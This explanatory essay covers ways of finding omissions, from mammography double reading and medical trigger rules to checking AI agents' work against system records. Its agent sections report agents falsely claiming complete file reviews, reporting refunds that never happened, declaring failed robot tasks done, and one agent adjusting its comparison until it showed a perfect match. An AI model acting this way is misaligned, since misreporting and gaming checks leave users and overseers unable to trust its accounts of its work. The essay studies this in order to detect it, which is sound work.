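Many hospitals have a second radiologist read each screening mammogram. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014) cites estimates that double reading increases the number of cancers found by 4% to 15%. It also describes the practice as too expensive and impractical for most countries.

The benefit depends on whether the second reader misses the same cancers as the first. Suppose each reader finds a share *p* of cancers and their misses are unrelated. Together they would find

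*p* + (1 − *p*) × *p*

The second term is the gain from the second reader. As a share of the cancers the first reader finds, it equals 1 − *p*, the first reader's miss rate. According to the same source, the miss rate in screening is 10% to 25%, so two readers with unrelated misses should find 10% to 25% more cancers than one. The reported gains are smaller, probably because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different studies.

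A second reader can also increase false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and one reader's suspicion is enough to recall a patient, the two could recall up to 20% of healthy patients. Asking a third person to settle disagreements reduces false alarms, but that person may dismiss a cancer that only one reader saw.

AI can take the place of the second reader. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* by combining radiologists' readings with an independent AI reading. Detection rose significantly without a loss of specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The AI reads the image itself instead of commenting on the radiologist's answer, so neither can influence the other.

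Asking the same model repeatedly is a much weaker form of double reading, since combining eight answers did little for Fox and colleagues' judges.

### One reviewer for missing functions

Reviewers can also divide the work so that each looks for a different kind of fault. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested this with 48 graduate students, who worked in teams of three to review software requirements, the documents that state what a program should do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and reported it under the same main title.

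Each team had two hours to inspect a document, then met to combine its findings. One document described a system for monitoring water levels and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers had not planted any of the faults, which included both missing and incorrect information.

Some teams received only a classification of faults and searched in their own way. Others also received a checklist, which was the same for every member. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different set of instructions, called a scenario. One member looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions. The table shows the average share of known faults that the teams found.

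| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own approach | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Separate scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Teams with scenarios found the most faults in every comparison, although the scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and give reviewers no method for answering them. A scenario gives reviewers a procedure. In the one for missing functions, for example, the reviewer identifies the precision the system requires and then checks whether the document specifies it. This resembles tracing, because the reviewer works out what should be there before looking for it.

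The evidence for this method is weaker than it looks in the table. Each average for the professionals comes from only two teams. The rates combine all kinds of fault, so they don't show how many missing functions the specialist reviewer found. Not all later replications by other researchers found an advantage for scenarios. Dividing the work by type of fault is a reasonable way to review AI output, but these experiments don't establish that it finds more omissions.

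The team meetings added nothing overall. Student teams first found 3.9% of the known faults in meetings, but failed to report 7.2% of the faults a member had already found. For professionals, the figures were 5.0% and 6.7%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of reporting a fault, or that the reviewer may have forgotten it. Keeping every reviewer's written findings would avoid these losses, though someone would still have to sort out the false alarms.

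### Flagging possible omissions in the source

The CARE system checks AI-written medical summaries against their sources. It flags sentences in the summary that the source doesn't seem to support, and sentences in the source that seem important but missing from the summary. The reviewer sees both sets of flags and decides what to change.

To find omissions, a model rates each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. It does this five times, and the program averages the ratings. The program flags the sentence if its importance and its lack of coverage both reach their thresholds. For each document, Bedi and colleagues measure the failure rate as

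(number of true omissions left unflagged) ÷ (number of true omissions)

A document with no omissions scores 0. The target was an average of at most 15%, with 95% confidence. The procedure starts with thresholds that flag every sentence and tests gradually stricter pairs on documents with known omissions. It stops at the first pair not shown to meet this target, then chooses the pair with the fewest flags from those that were. This takes at least 19 documents, because even if the flags caught every omission in *n* documents, the p-value could be no lower than 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 19.

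The program has to set the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, 18.8% to 49.8% of omissions went unflagged.

With both thresholds set properly, CARE met its target in all five collections, but often by flagging most of the source.

| Source | Average number of sentences | Sentences flagged | Omissions flagged |
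|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from chest X-rays | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Records of hospital stays | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Biomedical research articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% |

For an average conversation, the reviewer gets about 15 flagged sentences, of which roughly five are true omissions. For the discharge summaries, the reviewer gets 236 flagged sentences, so the flags save little reading. Part of the problem is that omissions are defined very broadly. In the three collections with the longest sources, between 43.5% and 61.0% of the source sentences were labelled as important omissions, which is more than a summary a small fraction of the source's length could include.

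Bedi and colleagues also tested CARE with three clinicians, who completed 75 reviews of summaries of conversations and hospital stays. They had the source and were told to highlight important content missing from the summary, then edit the summary. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions. They would probably find fewer in ordinary work, because in the study they knew to look for missing content and spent more than 11 minutes on each review.

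With CARE, the clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper's main figure is 79.0%, which also counts every omission CARE flagged, whether or not a clinician acted on it. Reviews took 11.3 minutes on average with CARE and 11.4 without it.

There was no sign that the flags drew attention away from other omissions, as the CAD marks may have done. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions in these reviews, and the clinicians found about half of the rest (22.3 of 43.3 percentage points), close to the rate they achieved without CARE. This comparison is approximate, because the unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to find than average. CARE flagged a much larger share of omissions, roughly 89%, in the earlier tests on the same kinds of document. The two figures were averaged differently, which may account for some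 of the gap.

The labels are uncertain. GPT-5 labeled which sentences were true omissions, and even two clinicians often disagreed about this when labeling the conversations. By one clinician's labels, CARE left 6.7% of the omissions in the conversations unflagged, but by the other's it left 21.0%, which is above the target.

Showing clinicians more omissions did not clearly produce better summaries. When a model checked the edited versions, the number of omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. Clinicians did not score the final summaries. The software also did not record whether they accepted or rejected each flag, so it isn't known whether they overlooked the additional omissions or decided the missing information wasn't needed.

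## Finding steps that were never taken, in clinics and in agent logs

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to replace a leaked access key. The agent issues a new key, updates the three services that used the old one, confirms that they work, and reports that it has replaced the leaked key. Every line of its log is accurate, but the agent never revokes the old key, so whoever found it can still use it.

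A reviewer who checks the log line by line will find nothing wrong. Error messages may not help either, because faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal, as *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found. *Dittany* (2026) points out that every agent in such a system can complete its assigned work while part of the user's request remains undone.

To find the omission, the reviewer has to know which steps the log should contain and when each was due. For more than a decade, medical researchers have used rules about which steps are due, and when, to find patients whose abnormal test results nobody followed up.

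### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), which treats a program's run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. For example, "The agent must never delete the customer database" is a safety property, and a log that ends with the deletion proves a violation.

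A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite log can prove that a run violates one, because the good thing could still happen after the log ends. The requirement that the agent eventually revoke the old key is a liveness property of the kind Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Even a year-long log with no revocation doesn't prove that the agent violated this requirement.

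A deadline makes the requirement checkable. Once the time has passed, no later event can put things right, so a missed deadline is a bad thing in Alpern and Schneider's sense. The rule becomes: whenever event *p* occurs, step *q* must follow within time *t*. More exactly, for every *p* at time *s*, there must be a *q* at some time *u* such that

*s* ≤ *u* ≤ *s* + *t*

At any moment, a program can check the rule for each occurrence of *p*. The rule is met if *q* happened by the deadline, pending if *q* has not happened but the deadline is still ahead, and broken if the deadline passed without *q*.

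The end of a run can also serve as the deadline. Alpern and Schneider treat a stopped program as repeating its final state forever, so a key that is still valid in that state stays valid. In practice, this works only if nobody else will act on the system after the agent finishes.

Some steps must come before a particular event, so a rule requiring them doesn't need a time limit. If an agent must back up a database before changing it, a backup that hasn't been made is overdue as soon as the change begins.

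A list of forbidden actions can't replace rules about required ones, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Lamport's *Liveness* gives the example of a rule that two processes must never be in a protected section of a program at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any process in satisfies this rule.

### Trigger rules for abnormal test results

In medicine, electronic triggers are programs that search patient records for signs of a missed or delayed diagnosis. The ones for missed follow-up are trigger rules that flag a case when a required step does not follow a given event within a set time. In *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) applied six such rules to records from the US veterans' health system. The table gives the main parts of four of them.

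| Abnormal result | Examples of patients the rule excludes | Examples of steps that count as follow-up | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood in a stool test | Colonoscopy in the past three years; aged under 40 or over 75 | Colonoscopy; referral to a gastroenterologist | 60 days |
| More than 50 red blood cells per microscope field in urine | Urinary infection; recent kidney stones | Urology visit; scan of the abdomen or pelvis | 60 days |
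| Chest image marked as suspicious for cancer | Known lung cancer; active tuberculosis | Repeat image; visit to a lung specialist; biopsy | 30 days |
| Mammogram rated "probably benign" | Breast cancer diagnosis in the past year | Repeat mammogram; ultrasound; biopsy | 7 months |

The exclusions reduce false alarms by removing patients who don't need the usual follow-up, such as those who are terminally ill. The rules also accept any of several responses, since doctors can reasonably choose different ones. The deadline is a compromise, because a shorter one would flag patients who already have an appointment and a longer one would leave neglected patients waiting.

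Writing a good rule takes several attempts. *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* describes how Knoll and colleagues developed a rule to find patients with very high blood sugar who had not had a repeat test. Clinicians read a random sample of the flagged records and suggested ways to reduce false alarms. The team revised the rule and repeated the process, twenty records at a time, until reviews led to no more changes. Reviewers then read flagged and unflagged records without knowing which ones the rule had flagged.

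Reviewers can estimate how many missed follow-ups the rule fails to find only if they also read unflagged records. With flagged records alone, they can calculate the rule's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Earlier studies had found positive predictive values of 56% to 82% for the rules that Rajan and colleagues used.

### A trial that told doctors about the delays

In a randomised trial published in 2015, Murphy, Singh and colleagues tested whether trigger rules lead to faster follow-up. *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) summarises the results and examines how the providers responded. The researchers applied the rules to the records of about 118,400 patients and randomly assigned half of the 72 primary-care providers, some of whom were nurse practitioners or physician assistants,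 to receive messages about delays. According to Medical Xpress (2015), the deadlines were 30 days for suspected lung cancer, 60 for colorectal and 90 for prostate.

Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic 'trigger' can identify cancer red flags, reduce diagnostic delays* reports that 10,673 patients had abnormal findings. The rules flagged 1,256 of them, or 11.8%. The researchers read the flagged records and confirmed that 749 patients needed follow-up, a positive predictive value of 60%. After excluding patients whose doctors had left, they compared 369 patients whose doctors received messages with 364 whose doctors did not.

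For suspected colorectal cancer, the median time to a diagnostic evaluation was 104 days with the messages and 200 without them. For suspected prostate cancer, 40% of patients had an evaluation within 144 days with the messages and within 192 without them. The times for suspected lung cancer did not differ significantly, but that comparison included only 19 patients. By the final review, seven months after the abnormal results, 73.4% of patients in the message group and 52.2% of the others had received an evaluation. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 13 patients in the message group and 10 of the others, too few to show whether earlier follow-up improved patients' health.

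Most flagged cases led to follow-up only after a phone call. The researchers first sent a secure email, and only 41 of the 369 cases (11.1%) led to follow-up. They then phoned the doctors or their nurses about the remaining 328, and 225 (68.6%) led to follow-up. Telling the clinic director led to follow-up in 5 of the last 11 cases. Some of these patients would have received an evaluation anyway, as half of the comparison group did.

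Meyer and colleagues also counted a documented decision to wait as follow-up, because the rule was meant to find patients whom nobody had dealt with. For example, a doctor might choose to monitor a raised prostate test result before ordering anything else.

### Later trials and larger searches

Giving clinics the rules without chasing individual cases has been less successful. Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, ran a randomised trial at veterans' medical centres, 11 of which completed it. The centres received trigger programs, a catalogue of possible improvements and six months of coaching. The average follow-up rate went from 76.0% before the coaching to 75.4% during it for suspected colorectal cancer, and from 72% to 69.2% for suspected lung cancer. Neither change was significant after adjusting for the centre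 and the month.

A modest benefit remains possible, because the confidence intervals included improvements of up to about 5 or 6 percentage points and the researchers had designed the trial to detect gains of 11 or 12. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial. The contrast with the 2015 trial is still informative, because there researchers checked each flag and followed up with the doctor responsible. In the later trial, local teams tracked monthly totals and chose their own improvements. Ten of the 11 centres gave patients easier access to their results, but only five monitored for breakdowns in how staff reviewed and communicated results, and none gave clinicians more time to act on them.

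Contacting the patient may help too. The ASCO Post describes a 2023 trial by Atlas and colleagues that tested electronic reminders about overdue follow-up of abnormal cancer screening results at 44 primary-care practices. Follow-up was more timely where practices combined the reminders with a letter and a phone call to the patient.

Missed follow-up appears to be common. Between 2006 and 2019, Rajan and colleagues' rules flagged an average of 24.7% of abnormal results at each facility for a liver cancer test and 56.0% for blood tests that suggested iron-deficiency anaemia, a possible sign of colorectal cancer. These figures include false alarms, because nobody checked the records to remove them. The health system spent about $2 billion reorganising primary care into coordinated teams, but for most of the tests, the reorganisation was associated with only a short-term fall in the share of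 results flagged.

Trigger rules work less well for mistakes such as premature closure, which leave no obvious overdue step. Programs can instead look for a later event that suggests a missed diagnosis. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, one rule flagged patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature and were hospitalized soon afterwards. Of the 104 flagged records, 31 (30%) contained a missed opportunity for diagnosis. Filtering the flags with a machine-learning model raised this share, the positive predictive value, to 93%. For a similar rule about dizziness, it rose from 48% to 92%.

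The filter also removed some real errors, 5 of the 31 in the abdominal pain group and 3 of the 39 in the dizziness group. A clinic with little time to read records might accept that loss. However, the samples are small, and the comparison covers only records that the original rules had flagged.

### Which steps people tend to leave out

Nobody can write a rule for every step of every task. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, argued that steps with certain characteristics are especially likely to be forgotten and can be identified in advance. Reason asked 95 people to rate 15 possible photocopying omissions. As predicted, leaving the last original in the machine was rated highest.

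The last page of the original is easy to leave on the glass because the person already has the copies and has no next page to put there, which would have revealed the one left behind. Reason did not watch people use a photocopier, so the ratings reflect what they believed about their mistakes, but the example will be familiar to most people who have used one.

Revoking an old key comes at a similar point in its task, when the services already work with the new key and no later step fails if the old one stays active. Cancelling temporary permissions and deleting test data are similar. These clean-up steps are good candidates for rules, although an agent might also omit steps that a person would rarely forget.

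Reason's remedy was a reminder at the right time and place. When the agent issues the new key, it could receive an instruction to revoke the old one once every service has switched over. A trigger rule would then check whether the agent had revoked the old key.

### Rules for the leaked key

The company in the example could write the following rules. The evidence comes from the systems involved, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

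| Trigger | Required step | Evidence in the system's state | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a leaked key | Revoke that key | The provider lists the key as revoked, and a test request with it fails | One hour after the report |
| The agent issues a replacement key | Switch every service that used the old key | Each service's settings contain the new key's identifier | Before the old key is revoked |
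| Someone reports a leaked key | Look for misuse of that key | A saved search of the access records covers the whole period from leak to revocation | 24 hours after the report |
| The agent receives temporary administrator rights | Remove those rights | The list of permissions no longer includes them | Before the agent's final report |

Suppose the security team reports the leak at 10:00. The agent issues the new key at 10:05, finishes updating the services at 10:20 and reports success at 10:22. At 10:30 the first rule is still pending. At 11:00 the provider still lists the old key as active, so the program flags the task. If the deadline were the agent's final report instead, the program would flag the task at 10:22, when the agent could still finish the job.

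The first rule starts with the report of the leak because a rule that started with the new key would never apply to an agent that failed to issue one. Medical triggers have the same weakness, since they can't flag an abnormal result if nobody ordered the test.

Checking the provider's records also avoids two mistakes. Someone who reads only the agent's log might see a request to revoke the key and think it was revoked, when the provider had rejected the request. Or they might see no request and think the key was still active, when a colleague had already revoked it by hand.

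Like the medical rules, this one needs exceptions. If one service can't use the new key yet, an agent that revokes the old one to satisfy the rule would take that service offline. A responsible person should be able to record a reason for waiting and set a new deadline, just as doctors in the 2015 trial could document a decision to delay.

### Required work missing from agents' output

Early research on agents found this kind of omission. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts failures into 14 types, based on 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks. One type is premature termination, in which an agent stops before finishing the task, and another is missing or incomplete verification of the output. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents, these made up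 6.2% and 8.2% of the failures.

Later work has made the categories more specific. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes a type called "filing with a request outstanding", which it matches to premature termination. That type would be easy to turn into a rule that, before an agent submits its work, every request it has made must have either an answer or a recorded decision to go ahead without one.

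An agent's work can also pass every test and still lack something the project requires. For its *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked adequate documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

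Four submissions from an early-2025 model are weak evidence about current agents. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had project maintainers review 296 submissions that had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted them at a rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. But they often objected to wordy code or departures from the project's conventions, so the gap doesn't measure omissions alone. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompts would probably fix many of the problems.

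*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines an omission much like the one in the leaked-key example. Fixing a program often requires removing old code. In one of the paper's examples, a developer deleted an obsolete statement, while a model kept it and added a condition to bypass it. Both versions passed the same tests.

The researchers chose 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, in which much of the developer's fix deleted code. They added a check to each task that failed if the old code was still there. Four models made 136 attempts. Of these, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% passed both the original tests and the new check. About a third of the fixes that passed the original tests had therefore kept code that the developer removed.

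Keeping the code isn't always a mistake, because a different fix may work just as well. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark of 200 tasks that required only deletions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 79% of them correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74%. Explicitly telling models to delete the code without a workaround changed their success rates by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points, although some models then deleted too much.

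Tests of the services in the leaked-key example would have the same blind spot, because they would all pass with the new key whether or not the old one still worked. The company needs a test that tries the old key and passes only if the key is rejected.

### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

An unfinished task is more harmful when the agent says it is done, because the user has no reason to look further. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens in file reviews. They gave 12 models five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security problems. Each set was short enough for every model to process at once, and nothing prevented the agents from opening every file.

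The measurement is a good example of a trigger rule for agents. The agent must read each file in the set before the final report, and the evidence that it did so is text from the file in the results of its actions. The researchers set a lenient standard and accepted a single line found only in that file.

Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, either claiming that the review was complete (52.8%) or not disclosing the gap (27.5%). The table shows the results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

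| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

This single measure of misleading reports understates how differently the models described the files they left unopened. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a complete review but often didn't mention the unopened files. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it always either admitted this or wrongly claimed to have read everything.

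Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. In a separate experiment, agents covered more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A program checked which files the agents had opened, but a model judged what their reports claimed, so the split between the last three columns is less certain. All the tasks were file reviews, and agents may be more reliable when skipping a step causes a visible error.

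Developers have found similar behaviour in their own tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety test reports, for its Claude 5 models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

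### Checking the system instead of the report

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told simulated customers with what they had changed in the company's database. In one example, an agent said it had updated a flight reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Advani calls this false success and found it in 616 of 9,876 runs (about 6%), which made up 36% of the runs that failed.

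False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the agent's actions had worked. This suggests that an independent check discourages or corrects false claims. However, the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani had only one set of tasks with such a check.

Model judges were poor at detecting false success from a transcript. Advani tried five models with several prompts, including a checklist and one with the full task specification. None distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUC above 0.65. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task.

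A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better, with an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. A company could use it to decide which conversations to examine first. But it relies on how agents tend to write when they have failed, and that may change with the next model. If the company can query the database, it can check directly whether the refund exists.

Agents sometimes claim to have finished a task even though they have evidence that they haven't. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. When the researchers showed a fresh model only the final images that the agents had already received, it identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

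Telling agents when an individual action failed helped only slightly, reducing the share of failed attempts in which they claimed to have completed the task from 87.5% to 81.2%. Retrying failed actions automatically reduced the share to 75.0%, but the agents completed no more tasks. An agent can carry out every action successfully and still not achieve what the user wanted, so the final check has to cover the whole task.

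Asking the agent to verify its own work has similar limits. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified every requirement. The agents had no access to the grading standard, so they had to devise their own checks. One agent, which had to reproduce a picture exactly, changed which frames it was comparing until the difference was zero, then reported a perfect match.

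### Programs that enforce the rules

Software can check required steps while agents are still working. *Maat* (2026) describes a program that compares work with a written contract whenever one agent hands it to another. The program applies fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Its checks include whether every required field is there and whether details such as names stay consistent between agents. The paper maps these checks to several MAST failures, including missing verification, but describes the mapping as conceptual and does not claim to have solved those failures.

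A contract could require the agent to state whether it has revoked the old key. But as with the structured radiology forms, the program would catch only a blank answer, not a false "yes". *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's report on its progress can help diagnose problems, but that it is unsafe to rely on the report alone when software can get the same information from trusted records of the run.

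Relying on such reports can also stop sound work. In one set-up in the same study, the software ended a task if the agent left out a required progress marker. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, while missing markers ended 22.7%, including work the agents might otherwise have finished.

Checks at each handoff can also miss a step that was assigned to no agent. If one agent is responsible for issuing keys and another for updating services, both can fulfil their contracts without either revoking the old key. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checks on each component can't replace a check on the whole system. The rule about revocation therefore has to apply to the task, whichever agent is working on it.

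The main limit of these programs is that someone has to write down what the agent must do. If the company never thinks to require revoking the old key, the program will pass work that omits this step, and the company may trust that work more because it passed. A model can suggest rules, but models are generally worse at listing requirements than at judging them. Existing procedures and past incidents are better starting points, and each newly discovered omission can become a new rule.

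Agent systems have one advantage over clinics, because software can keep a task open until the evidence appears. The researchers in the 2015 trial could only email and telephone until a doctor responded. But the wording of the rule for closing a task then matters more, because an agent under pressure to finish may do the least that satisfies it. If Smyth and colleagues' measure became a requirement, an agent could meet it by reading one line of each file. A rule that the old key must no longer work is harder to satisfy without doing the job.

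## Estimating how many omissions remain unfound

A reviewer who finds nine omissions in a batch of notes has found nearly all of them if the batch contained ten, but less than a third if it contained 30. Software companies face the same problem when they decide whether to inspect a document again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) points out that an inspection may find unusually few defects because the document is good or because the inspection was poor.

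To estimate how many omissions are left, someone has to find out how often the reviewer misses one.

### Planting omissions on purpose

The most direct way is to plant some omissions and count how many the reviewer finds. If planted omissions are as easy to find as natural ones, the detection rate is the same for both. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills for testing software. If the reviewer finds *s* of *S* planted omissions and *n* natural ones, then

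natural omissions in total ≈ *n* × *S* ÷ *s*

For example, a hospital plants 10 omissions in a batch of AI-written notes, and the reviewer finds 6 of them along with 30 natural ones. The estimated detection rate is 60%, so the batch had about 50 natural omissions and about 20 remain unfound. This estimate is rough, because a reviewer who finds 6 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, which would leave between 6 and 66 natural omissions unfound. If the hospital had planted 100 omissions and the reviewer had found 60, the range would be about 13 to 30.

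Planted omissions may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate of unfound omissions too low. Someone who deletes a sentence from a note may leave an awkward gap, and will probably choose a fact that obviously matters. Musa and others made the same objection to Mills's method for software, arguing that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

Planted omissions can also be harder to find than natural ones. Careful researchers discard deletions that leave traces, and Fox and colleagues discarded many of theirs for this reason, but natural omissions may leave traces too. A planted omission is often the only fault in its note, which may partly explain why Fox and colleagues' judges caught a smaller share of faulty notes on their benchmark than among notes from commercial scribes.

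Reusing real faults makes a test more realistic. Briand and colleagues studied documents in which researchers had put back defects that the original developers had made. A hospital could do the same with omissions found in past audits, but the test would still lack the ones that everyone misses.

### Why planted faults should be rare

Airports routinely plant faults using threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this and that airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Screeners rated two-thirds of the images in a sample as realistic. The rest had visible flaws or showed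 unlikely situations, which may have made them easier to spot than a real weapon.

Real threats in baggage are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched simulated baggage, and their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes this to people looking at fewer objects when targets are rare and wanting stronger evidence before reporting a target.

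A test with many planted faults can therefore make reviewers look better than they are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single test session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed in ordinary work.

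If the department had found 100 real cancers, the miss rate in the test session would imply that it had missed about 14 more, while the miss rate for cases planted in its ordinary work would imply about 43. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists knew that the test session was a study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, possibly because its task was easy.

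Evans and colleagues suggest planting cases as a routine audit. Their system gave the planted cases fictitious names and kept the results out of the official record. A hospital that planted omissions in AI-written notes would need a similar safeguard to keep the incomplete notes out of real patients' files.

Omissions are much more common in AI-written notes than cancers are in screening, but some kinds can still be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers might likewise catch a common omission, such as missing follow-up advice, but overlook a rarer one, such as a missing allergy.

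Planting faults can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Some blocks included extra displays with a known target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, these displays raised the detection rate for the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly more false alarms. In another, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. If the same is true of notes, a hospital that plants only allergy omissions will make its reviewers better at noticing missing allergies, and the detection rate it measures won't apply to missing test results.

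### Testing each faulty note with its sound twin

The hospital also has to include complete notes in the test to measure false alarms. Even then, a reviewer who flags everything looks good on some common scores. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of clinical notes in three languages. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which was correct in only one of them. The models saw one note at a time and had to decide whether it contained an error.

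Studies of this kind often report F1. If half of the notes are faulty, a model that flags every note has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A model that flags every note can get a respectable F1 score, although it can't tell a faulty note from the correct one it is paired with. Zhang and Beheshti therefore also counted how often a model got both notes in a pair right. On this measure, flagging everything scores 0 and random guessing scores 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than 25%, even though F1 scores reached 0.80. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

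The 25% standard is too harsh for a cautious reviewer, because the share of pairs a reviewer gets right can't exceed its detection rate. Fox and colleagues' pipeline detects 24.6% of notes with omissions, so it would score just below a coin toss, although its flags are far more informative. A fairer score is the share of pairs the reviewer gets right minus the share it gets exactly backwards. This always equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and any kind of guessing scores zero. The pipeline scores about 22 percentage points. Zhang and Beheshti's models range from about zero for Mistral 7B, which flagged roughly nine in ten notes whether or not they were faulty, to about 21 points for Qwen 3-32B. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this difference as its main score.

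Zhang and Beheshti's results don't show how well models detect omissions, because the errors in the public data sets they used are all wrong statements. Most of the models they tested were also fairly small. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on a single test set. The same test would work for omissions if each note with an omission were paired with its complete version.

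### Comparing what two reviewers find

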